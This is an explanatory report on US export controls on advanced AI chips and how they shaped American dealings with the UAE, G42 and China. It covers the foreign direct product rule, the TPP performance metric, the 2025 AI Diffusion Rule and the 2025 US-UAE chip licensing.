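# AI Chip Access in Relations between the United States, the UAE and China

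## What are AI chips, and how does the United States control who gets them?

AI chips are the processors in large data centers that do the calculations needed to train and run AI models. The United States controls who may buy the best ones. It can do this because American companies design them and factories use American tools to make them, even though most are made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began restricting their sale to China in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) tied the restrictions to China's military modernization and its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces.

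The same controls have since shaped American relations with the Gulf states, especially the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has the money and energy for very large data centers but makes no advanced chips. The Gulf and China are hard to treat separately because a chip sent to Abu Dhabi could be shipped on to China, or a Chinese company could rent it remotely.

### What an AI chip does

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Running the model means multiplying grids of those numbers by grids of input data, and nearly all of that work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, over and over. An ordinary processor is designed to handle varied instructions, while an AI chip gives up some of that flexibility to do many of these multiply-and-add steps at once. Nvidia (2022) says the H100, a chip it launched that year, has 528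 "Tensor Cores", which are circuits specialized for this step that all run in parallel.

These chips also trade precision for speed. A number that takes up 16 bits is more exact than one that takes up 8, but the H100 gets through twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, and the numbers need half the memory. AI models tolerate a good deal of rounding, so developers often take the trade. (It also complicates any attempt to state a chip's power in a single figure, which is what the export rules have to do.)

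Advanced AI requires far more than one chip. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but chips in a big training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this rough estimate assumes 40 percent of the peak. At that rate, a single chip would need about 8,000 years to train a model using 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, while 30,000 chips would need a little over three months.

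Large models also need many chips because of the memory they take up. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's specification, so holding one copy of the model takes 25 chips. The chips must exchange results constantly, so they are placed close together in one building and connected by very fast links. A government or company therefore needs a cluster of chips for frontier AI. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip exports to most countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security named "large clusters" of advanced chips as its concern.

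### Why so few companies can supply them

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and its American rival AMD designs the closest substitutes on the open market. Neither owns a factory to make them, so both rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's most advanced processors. The chips are difficult to make. For Nvidia's H100, TSMC fits 80 billion transistors onto a piece of silicon of 814 square millimeters, less than three centimeters on a side, using a process it adapted for Nvidia.

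TSMC in turn depends on ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the finest patterns on a modern chip. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data so that its arithmetic circuits don't idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

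Even a rich country can't make its own advanced AI chips without a competitive design, a factory able to produce it, lithography machines from ASML and a supply of high-bandwidth memory. A shortage of any one of these stops production, which is the main reason export controls on AI chips can work.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", when an item changes hands inside a foreign country. But a chip from a Taiwanese factory has never been in the United States, so there must be a separate legal basis for applying American law to it.

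The United States controls chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item falls under US export rules if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. For example, engineers design an Nvidia chip with American software, and TSMC makes it on production lines that include American machines. The chip therefore falls under the regulations before it leaves the factory. If a server maker in Taiwan then ships it to Abu Dhabi, the shipment needs whatever permission BIS requires for Abu Dhabi.

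The rule also covers chips that no American company designed. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign parties. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a BIS license to send those developers the chips they had designed. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) later extended the same reasoning to chipmaking equipment. For AI chips, the rule applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it rewrote other controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

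The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no police powers in Taiwan, but it can cut off a foundry that violates its rules from American technology, which no leading foundry could replace soon. Because a foundry may not know what a customer's design is for, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires it to presume that an advanced processor it makes is a controlled data-center chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption by, for example, obtaining a statement of the chip's performance from a designer BIS has approved, or attesting that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, well under half the H100's count. Since November 2026, foundries have had fewer ways to overcome the presumption when BIS has not approved the designer.

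### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need permission, BIS has to rank them. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the 2025 rule defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The datasheet figure already includes this doubling, so one can simply multiply it by the number of bits.

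Nvidia's datasheet advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. According to a footnote, this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a model's weights, and the speed halves without it. TPP, the legal measure, uses the speed without sparsity, about 1,979 trillion operations per second. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast but each operation counts double, so the TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that designers gain no legal advantage by quoting speed at a higher precision.

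The GB300, among the most advanced chips in the Gulf deals, takes one more step because its official specification describes a rack of 72. Nvidia gives the rack 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity. Dividing by 72 gives 15,000 trillion per chip, the same number that appears in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a profile by the chip research firm. Multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 60,000. (At 8 bits the GB300 would come out at only about 40,000, since Nvidia sped up 4-bit work disproportionately. The highest result is the one that counts.)

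| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second, without sparsity | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 12.5 |

The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, just below the score of the A100, a chip from 2020. A second test uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 faces the same controls if its density reaches 5.92, so a manufacturer can't avoid them by dividing the same silicon into smaller chips. Somewhat weaker data-center chips fall into a lower tier.

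TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance but not its memory or networking. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory lets it run large models noticeably better. BIS has begun to correct for this. When it relaxed its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, it limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

### Licenses and country groups

An export license is the government's permission for a particular sale abroad. The exporter applies to BIS, naming the goods, the recipient and the intended use, and BIS decides together with other agencies. A sale that needs a license can still be approved. Its chances depend largely on the review policy, which is the officials' starting position on an application. The applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome is open under "case-by-case review".

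A license can also carry demanding conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for customers in China. To qualify, an exporter must certify that the exports won't delay American buyers' orders and that it will ship no more than half as much to China as to American customers. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The recipient must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users in China and several other countries.

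BIS can also let exporters sell chips without applying for a license. A license exception permits any sale that meets stated terms. License-free access, which matters most for the UAE, lets a named recipient receive controlled chips without a license for each sale.

The rules are stricter for some destinations than others, depending on their country group. Group A:5 includes close partners of the United States. Group D contains countries of concern, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be in several groups. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have long been in D:4, and so was the UAE until July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5. The groups govern far more than chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the official text of that change, gives the example of a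 drone under missile-technology controls. While the UAE was in D:4, an exporter couldn't use the ordinary exception for temporary exports to display the drone at a trade show there.

These controls can change quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, lets the agency issue rules without advance notice or public comment, and the UAE's move took effect on the day the text first appeared for public inspection. A buyer whose access depends on a BIS rule could therefore lose it under the next one. BIS also does not always write the rules itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November 2026 rule on renting chips over a network.

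### Destination, headquarters and end use

The United States can require an export license for a chip because of where it is going, where the company receiving it is based, or what it will be used for. A single sale can trigger more than one of these requirements.

The most familiar test for whether a chip export needs a license is its destination. The AI Diffusion Rule added a worldwide license requirement for the strongest chips to the regulations, but from May 2025 BIS enforced it by destination only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or another group of partners, A:6. In November 2026 BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, restored the narrower list and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Morrison Foerster reports that BIS saw a risk of diversion (chips moving on to buyers who may not have them). The UAE belongs to A:5, which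 would normally lift the requirement, but BIS kept it in force there for everyone except the UAE government and companies it has approved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a license to supply AI chips to any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the entity itself operates. This requirement dates from November 2023 and applies to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Dubai or Tokyo. Oddly, an H200 bound for a customer in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, while the same chip bound for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai faces a presumption of denial.

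End-use requirements depend on how the item will be used and what the seller knows about that use. The October 2022 controls included one for supercomputers in China, and older ones cover missile programs. These requirements long did not cover renting out computing power, because BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing it over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes that position and how BIS narrowed it in November 2026, when it began to require a license for chips that the seller knows will go into a data center supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

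Passing one test doesn't exempt a sale from the others. BIS states in the UAE rule that a company on the approved list still has to meet the end-use requirements. Some tests are also harder to check than others. The destination is on the shipping papers, but ownership takes some research, since a parent company may own the buyer through several subsidiaries. A chip's use can change years after delivery, when the seller no longer has it.

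### The companies in the Gulf trade

Nvidia is the main seller. The main buyer in the UAE is G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, rents out computing power. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, invests in AI companies and infrastructure. Because G42, Core42 and MGX are headquartered in Abu Dhabi, the destination test first determines what they can receive, and the end-use test then limits whom they can serve.

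Microsoft, the software and cloud company, operates its own data centers in the Gulf. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the intended user of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. Both companies are American, but the destination requirement still applies to them in the UAE. BIS has approved both by name. The main buyer of AI chips in Saudi Arabia is Humain, a state-owned AI company.

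## Why did Washington restrict chip sales to the Gulf?

Washington restricted chip sales to the Gulf mainly because officials feared that China would get the chips or the use of them. The first controls, in October 2022, applied only to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese work on nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and mass surveillance, and it reviewed most applications to sell them there with a presumption of denial. But the new rules did not require a license for sales to companies in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, which left an easy way around the controls.

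The government began to close this gap in the summer of 2023, before it had published a rule. That August, Nvidia told investors that officials had required licenses for some A100 and H100 sales to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia did not name the countries in its filing, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips*.

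Washington issued the general rule in October 2023, and it took effect on November 17. It extended the license requirement from China to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in a group of close partners. The UAE came under the rule through D:4, the missile-technology group, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. So did Saudi Arabia. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists the countries covered, which include all six Gulf monarchies, Egypt, Pakistan, Vietnam and most of Central Asia.

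The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the extension was meant to address the risk of chips being diverted from these countries to China and Macau. But it had drawn up the country groups years earlier for other purposes, and a country's record on missile technology is a poor guide to whether chips will be diverted from its data centers. BIS did not add Malaysia and Singapore to the list over diversion until November 2026. The Gulf's inclusion in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that anyone there had diverted chips.

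The October 2023 rule required sellers to seek approval for chip sales to the Gulf, but it did not ban those sales. BIS said it would generally presume approval for these countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Most Gulf buyers could therefore expect approval, but officials could still delay a sale, attach conditions or refuse it. This mattered most to buyers like G42, which had money, large plans and well-known Chinese partners.

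### G42's ties to China

G42 had several business ties to China. In early 2023 its investment arm, 42XFund, bought a stake worth more than $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf Business (2023). The fund also held a stake in a unit of the online retailer JD.com. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company under US sanctions, supplied G42's technology infrastructure. These ties were legal for an Emirati company, and American funds also owned ByteDance shares.

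Much of the rest comes from intelligence that the public can't examine. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had been pressing G42 to break with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and that the CIA had produced a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Fortune (2023) summarized the story and noted that it relied on officials who spoke on background. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee later reported that Peng, a former US citizen, once ran a social media app that American agencies had identified as a spying tool. But the alleged spying was for the Emirati government, so the claim doesn't bear directly on China.

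The most serious allegation became public only in 2025. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had gone to Huawei and that China had used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, identifies the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17 and says the technology improved their targeting and flight systems. If the report is right, it would explain why US officials pushed G42 so hard in 2023. But both accounts rely on the same Financial Times story, which cites unnamed sources, and neither says the technology included American AI chips.

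In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to the Commerce Secretary that G42 "works extensively" with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He asked Commerce to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. Listing would have cut them off from most American technology unless BIS licensed it.

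Gallagher's letter is more specific about Peng's connections than about anything G42 did. Citing press reports and documents the committee had reviewed, it says Peng was executive director of a Beijing company belonging to DarkMatter, an Emirati maker of surveillance tools that Gallagher called an affiliate of G42. It also says G42 worked with BGI, a Chinese genetics company. BIS had put some of BGI's subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023. Gallagher argued from these links that American hardware sold to G42 was at "significant risk" of diversion, but he gave no example of a diverted chip.

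G42 has denied any connection to the Chinese government or military, and Commerce never put it on the Entity List. The public evidence shows that G42 has Chinese equipment in its data centers and Chinese holdings in its portfolio, but not that it sent controlled chips to China. Even without proof of past diversion, and even if every allegation about Peng were false, a licensing official could reasonably worry that Huawei engineers who install and service a network may be working a few meters from the servers that the export rules are meant to protect.

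### What G42 changed to get American chips

Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes on AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reports that G42 made a secret deal with the Biden administration in 2023 to turn away from China, and that it agreed to divest after talks with the Commerce Department. The Jerusalem Post reports that Emirati officials learned from an intermediary what Washington expected before it would let G42 have sensitive technology.

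In December 2023, G42 announced that it would replace its Chinese hardware suppliers with American ones. Peng presented this as a business decision forced on his company. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times, as quoted by Fortune (2023). By early February 2024, G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies as well. Gallagher, who had written his letter five weeks earlier, welcomed the sales, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

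In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion. Its president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between the companies, which they negotiated with input from both governments and have not published. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a policy brief for a Georgetown University research center, pieces together its terms from public statements and press reports:

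- Both companies commit to follow US export controls and to guard against diversion of Microsoft's technology.
- G42 screens its customers in order to exclude Chinese ones.
- A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to check compliance.
- Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it doesn't have to rely on a court in the UAE.

These obligations are real, but Microsoft has a conflict of interest in enforcing them. It now owns part of G42 and would lose business if the partnership broke down, so it has reasons to overlook a minor breach. The US government's own means of enforcement is the export license. In September 2024 it approved advanced chips for a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operates, with limits on who may use them. G42 supplies the building, and Microsoft runs the chips and cloud software. Chavez finds that the assurance agreement appears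 to cover only these Microsoft-run systems, not any that G42 builds with other suppliers.

American officials were open about wanting the deal to push out Huawei. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a "positive development" in June 2024 for that reason. He said Washington had an interest in "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where it has a strong military or economic presence. He therefore wanted American rather than Chinese companies to build the Gulf's networks, in addition to keeping chips from leaking to China.

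Chavez calls G42's removal of Huawei equipment and sale of its Chinese holdings voluntary because the agreement with Microsoft required neither. Bloomberg's report of an earlier deal with the Commerce Department casts doubt on that description. Both accounts could be accurate, since G42 may have had no published legal duty to take these steps and still known that its chip supply depended on them.

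### Where the Chinese holdings went

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that 42XFund, which G42 had given up, was now managed by an Abu Dhabi investment company called Lunate and still held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. The fund remained under the control of G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the national security adviser. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, a conglomerate he chairs. Royal Group, his private investment firm and G42's parent company, owns most of that conglomerate.

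This seems inconsistent with the news of a sale five months earlier. Bloomberg could not establish what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets, so it is unclear whether the transfer broke the deal or only made it look less impressive. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Lunate's role raised questions about whether the arrangement served American goals. Some Pentagon officials already doubted that G42 would ever separate fully from China.

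The importance of the transfer depends on whether the concern is diversion or influence. A small shareholding in ByteDance gives ByteDance no access to a server in Abu Dhabi, so the removal of the Huawei equipment matters far more for preventing diversion. The objection is stronger if the concern is influence. Even after the fund moved from one of his companies to another, Sheikh Tahnoon still has money in China and reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing, and he still decides what G42 does.

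The episode says a good deal about American leverage. Without putting G42 on the Entity List, the United States got a foreign company to replace its hardware suppliers, give up a fund, take an American shareholder and director, and accept rules on whom it could serve. The rule behind all this formally presumed that Gulf buyers would get their licenses. The pressure came from the officials' freedom to say no, together with G42's belief that no other supplier could give it what Nvidia could. (Chinese suppliers remained active in the Gulf, which affects how long that belief will last.)

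G42 already worked with Microsoft and OpenAI, and it might have moved toward American technology anyway. But Peng's remark about having to choose, and the reported talks with Commerce, make the threat of being refused chips the most likely reason it moved when it did. Washington could trade chips for things an inspector can check, such as the brand of a network switch or a seat on a board, but it had much less influence over the loyalties and private investments of the man who controls the company.

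### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to replace this kind of bargaining with a global system. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) imposed a worldwide license requirement and set the terms on which each part of the world could get the most powerful AI chips. Analysts soon described the rule as sorting countries into three tiers, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists in full.

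Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and much of Western Europe. Companies based and operating there could obtain chips with few limits. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and countries under arms embargoes, including China, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. All other countries fell into Tier 2, which put the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in the same position as India, Israel and Switzerland.

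For each Tier 2 country BIS would presume approval until it had licensed chips with a combined TPP of 790 million over the three years from 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

for a whole country. This agrees with the figure of 49,901 from the think tank CSIS that TrendForce cites. Because BIS set the cap in processing power, a buyer of newer chips would have reached it with fewer of them. About 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s would have been enough.

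The country cap was only one of several routes, and the others could lead to much larger numbers:

| Route for a Tier 2 country | What the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license needed | One buyer, per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | The whole country, 2025–27 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| Ordinary licenses, after assurances between governments | The whole country, 2025–27 | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
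| Nationally approved operator | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universally approved operator | One Tier 1 company | 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country | depends on the company |

Chips owned by approved operators did not count toward the country's cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms. A Gulf state could therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 H100s, as long as the chips belonged to companies Washington had vetted. Microsoft could have applied for universal approval, which would have let it build in most of the world without a license for each shipment. But it would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in Tier 1. G42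 could have applied only for national approval, and only if the UAE's government had first reached an arrangement with Washington.

The conditions for approval resembled a general version of what G42 had just been through. An operator had to show that it no longer depended on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment, and that it had no ties to the militaries or military intelligence services of countries such as China. It had to disclose all but the smallest Chinese shareholdings, submit to yearly security audits and report its chips to BIS twice a year. National applicants also had to explain how they would prove that the chips were still in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

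Approved operators also could not train the most advanced closed AI models outside Tier 1 without permission, although they could run finished models there for customers. The same rule put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Under this system, Gulf data centers could have grown large but would mostly have run models trained elsewhere.

Even the generous route would have been too small for the UAE's later plans. According to Chavez, the first phase of Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, calls for around 100,000 GB300s. At 60,000 TPP each, they total 6 billion TPP, more than seven times the country cap. This total also exceeds the 2027 limit for a nationally approved company, so G42 could not have owned all of them.

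### Arguments over the rule, and its end

One purpose of the rule was to curb smuggling. According to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, traders had been re-exporting restricted Nvidia chips to China from countries that faced no restrictions, and Chinese clouds and marketplaces offered H100s in meaningful numbers. The 2023 rules covered the Gulf but left out many other places smugglers could use. A worldwide requirement would have closed those routes. BIS also wanted to limit where the largest clusters and most advanced models could be located, even if no chips were smuggled. It argued that setting caps three years ahead would let companies plan.

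Opponents of the caps could accept that smuggling is a problem and still argue that one buyer's smuggling is no reason to limit how many chips another buyer may have, if that other buyer passes a strict security review. Supporters could reply that reviews fail, and that a cap at least limits the damage when they do. In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, CSIS doubted that the government could make such an elaborate scheme work at all, and wrote that tightening rules is easier than enforcing them.

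The size of the cap was harder to defend than its existence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same allocation. India, with 1.4 billion people, would have received as much under ordinary licenses as the UAE, with about 11 million. A cap meant to reflect security risk would presumably vary with the risk each country presents, and one meant to reflect demand would vary even more.

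The debate over these details reflected a disagreement about how soon AI would matter. SemiAnalysis thought the restrictions were justified if AI would decide whether the United States or China leads the world. If AI's economic effects took much longer to appear, the firm expected the rules to do lasting harm to American competitiveness, because foreign customers would have years to find other suppliers.

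Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it and would write a replacement. Industry and several partner governments had protested against the rule. That May, President Trump also visited Abu Dhabi and announced an agreement with the UAE on AI, so the Gulf states returned to negotiating their access directly with Washington. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the Commerce Department later ruled out reviving the Diffusion Rule, calling it "burdensome".

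The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which of its provisions still applied. BIS removed most of them in November 2026, including the controls on model weights. It kept some provisions, including an exception that lets private manufacturers handle controlled chips abroad while they develop, produce or store them for customers outside the embargoed countries.

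## What did the 2025 US-UAE agreement promise, and what arrived?

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, and press reports described an accompanying draft quota of 500,000 advanced chips a year. By July 2026 Washington had licensed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, and G42 had received a first batch of unknown size. American companies in the UAE got their licenses earlier, though Microsoft is the only one known to have disclosed figures. G42 finished the campus's first two buildings in December 2026, but they were not yet running.

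### What the governments announced

Neither government published the text of the agreement, so its terms must be inferred from official statements. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), called the agreement the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" and described a campus of ten square miles with an initial capacity of one gigawatt. G42 would build the campus, and several American companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved its computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest clouds, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An Emirati cloud like G42's Core42 could qualify under the second category if Washington approved it.

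Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the campus would have its first 200 megawatts in 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). He also described a "Regulated Technology Environment", in which approved Emirati organizations would follow rules on physical security and cybersecurity. Outside experts would check their compliance, and both governments would oversee them.

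Al Otaiba listed Emirati investment in American digital infrastructure as the other half of the deal, without giving an amount. In its fact sheet on President Trump's visit, the White House said the UAE had committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi would therefore require at least five gigawatts in the United States, but the wording is loose. An Emirati fund that buys a small stake in a large American data center has invested in it, and the White House didn't explain how much of the data center's capacity would then count.

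Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt of capacity, was announced a week after the visit. OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate it. The network equipment maker Cisco, the Japanese investor SoftBank and Nvidia are also partners.

### The reported chip quota

None of these official statements gave a number of chips. The figure of 500,000 a year comes from a May 2025 Reuters report, which cited unnamed sources. They described a draft agreement that would run at least through 2027 and perhaps to 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of the chips each year, and the rest would go to American companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that built data centers in the UAE. The sources warned that the terms could still change. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a January 2026 report by Hussain for the New Lines Institute, still called the arrangement "preliminary".

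The quota of 500,000 chips a year does at least fit the size of the campus. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organization RAND, estimated that five gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Economy Middle East. That allows two kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking. At that power level, the quota would fill the campus in five years. If the arrangement ended in 2027, it would fill about three fifths of it.

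This makes the reported quota plausible, but not a commitment. Washington publicly promised to cooperate on a campus and on security, and it could have licensed a tenth of the reported chips without breaking any published term. The unofficial number still mattered a good deal to G42. A campus can be built in stages, but a company that expects 100,000 chips a year will order power equipment and sign up customers on a larger scale than one that expects 35,000 in total.

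### The first licenses went to American companies

The announcement did not itself permit any shipments, because the license requirement of 2023 still applied to the UAE.

Bloomberg reported the first approvals under the agreement in October 2025, five months after Trump's visit. They covered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE and included none for G42. According to the same report, BIS issued them after the UAE had made concrete plans to match the spending dollar for dollar with investment in the United States.

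In November 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had obtained licenses in September under "updated and stringent" safeguards, the first company to do so under the Trump administration. The licenses allowed Microsoft to ship GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s to the UAE. Smith added that Microsoft had already accumulated a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s there, equivalent to 21,500 A100s, under licenses from the Biden administration.

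These figures look larger than they are, since the A100 dates from 2020. Smith didn't explain how Microsoft made the conversion, but TPP, the measure in the export rules, gives a rough idea:

60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 5,000 GB300s

If Microsoft compared the chips at 16 bits, where the GB300's advantage is smaller, the license covered closer to 7,500 chips. Either way, it covered far fewer than the license G42 received two months later.

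### Approval for G42 and Humain

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized chip sales to G42 and to Saudi Arabia's Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the limit as "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. This could mean a joint total, but *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025), a Bloomberg brief, reports 35,000 for each company. The word "equivalent" lets a buyer choose other chips as long as their combined computing power stays within the limit.

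Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) values 35,000 GB300s at roughly $1 billion and notes that the announcement came during the Saudi crown prince's first visit to the United States since 2018. G42 and Humain received identical limits on the same day, even though they had different plans and G42 had a much longer history with American officials. That looks more like equal treatment of two allies than the result of two separate security reviews, although officials could have completed the reviews earlier and waited for the visit to announce the results.

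The license was still a large change for G42, which could now buy chips for itself. In 2024, the US government had allowed advanced chips into a G42 building only if Microsoft ran them.

The amount was small next to the company's plans. In a January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman called it modest compared with the roughly 500,000 chips that a single gigawatt requires. He thought the precedent mattered more than the quantity, since the two governments now had a legal mechanism they could reuse for much larger sales. Larger sales did follow, but in the UAE's case Washington gave up the mechanism in July 2026, when it granted G42 license-free access.

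### What the licenses required

Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which it did not publish. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to give details. Pietsch reports that on the day of the announcement BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements, so some practical details may have remained unsettled.

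Later statements suggest what the conditions covered. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce said that the security requirements for its chip deal with Qatar resembled those in its earlier deals in the region. It listed physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, which require a cloud company to establish who is renting its chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis of the July 2026 rule, also reports that export licenses had limited China's ability to use data centers in the UAE remotely. G42 therefore probably had to control physical and remote access and report on both to BIS.

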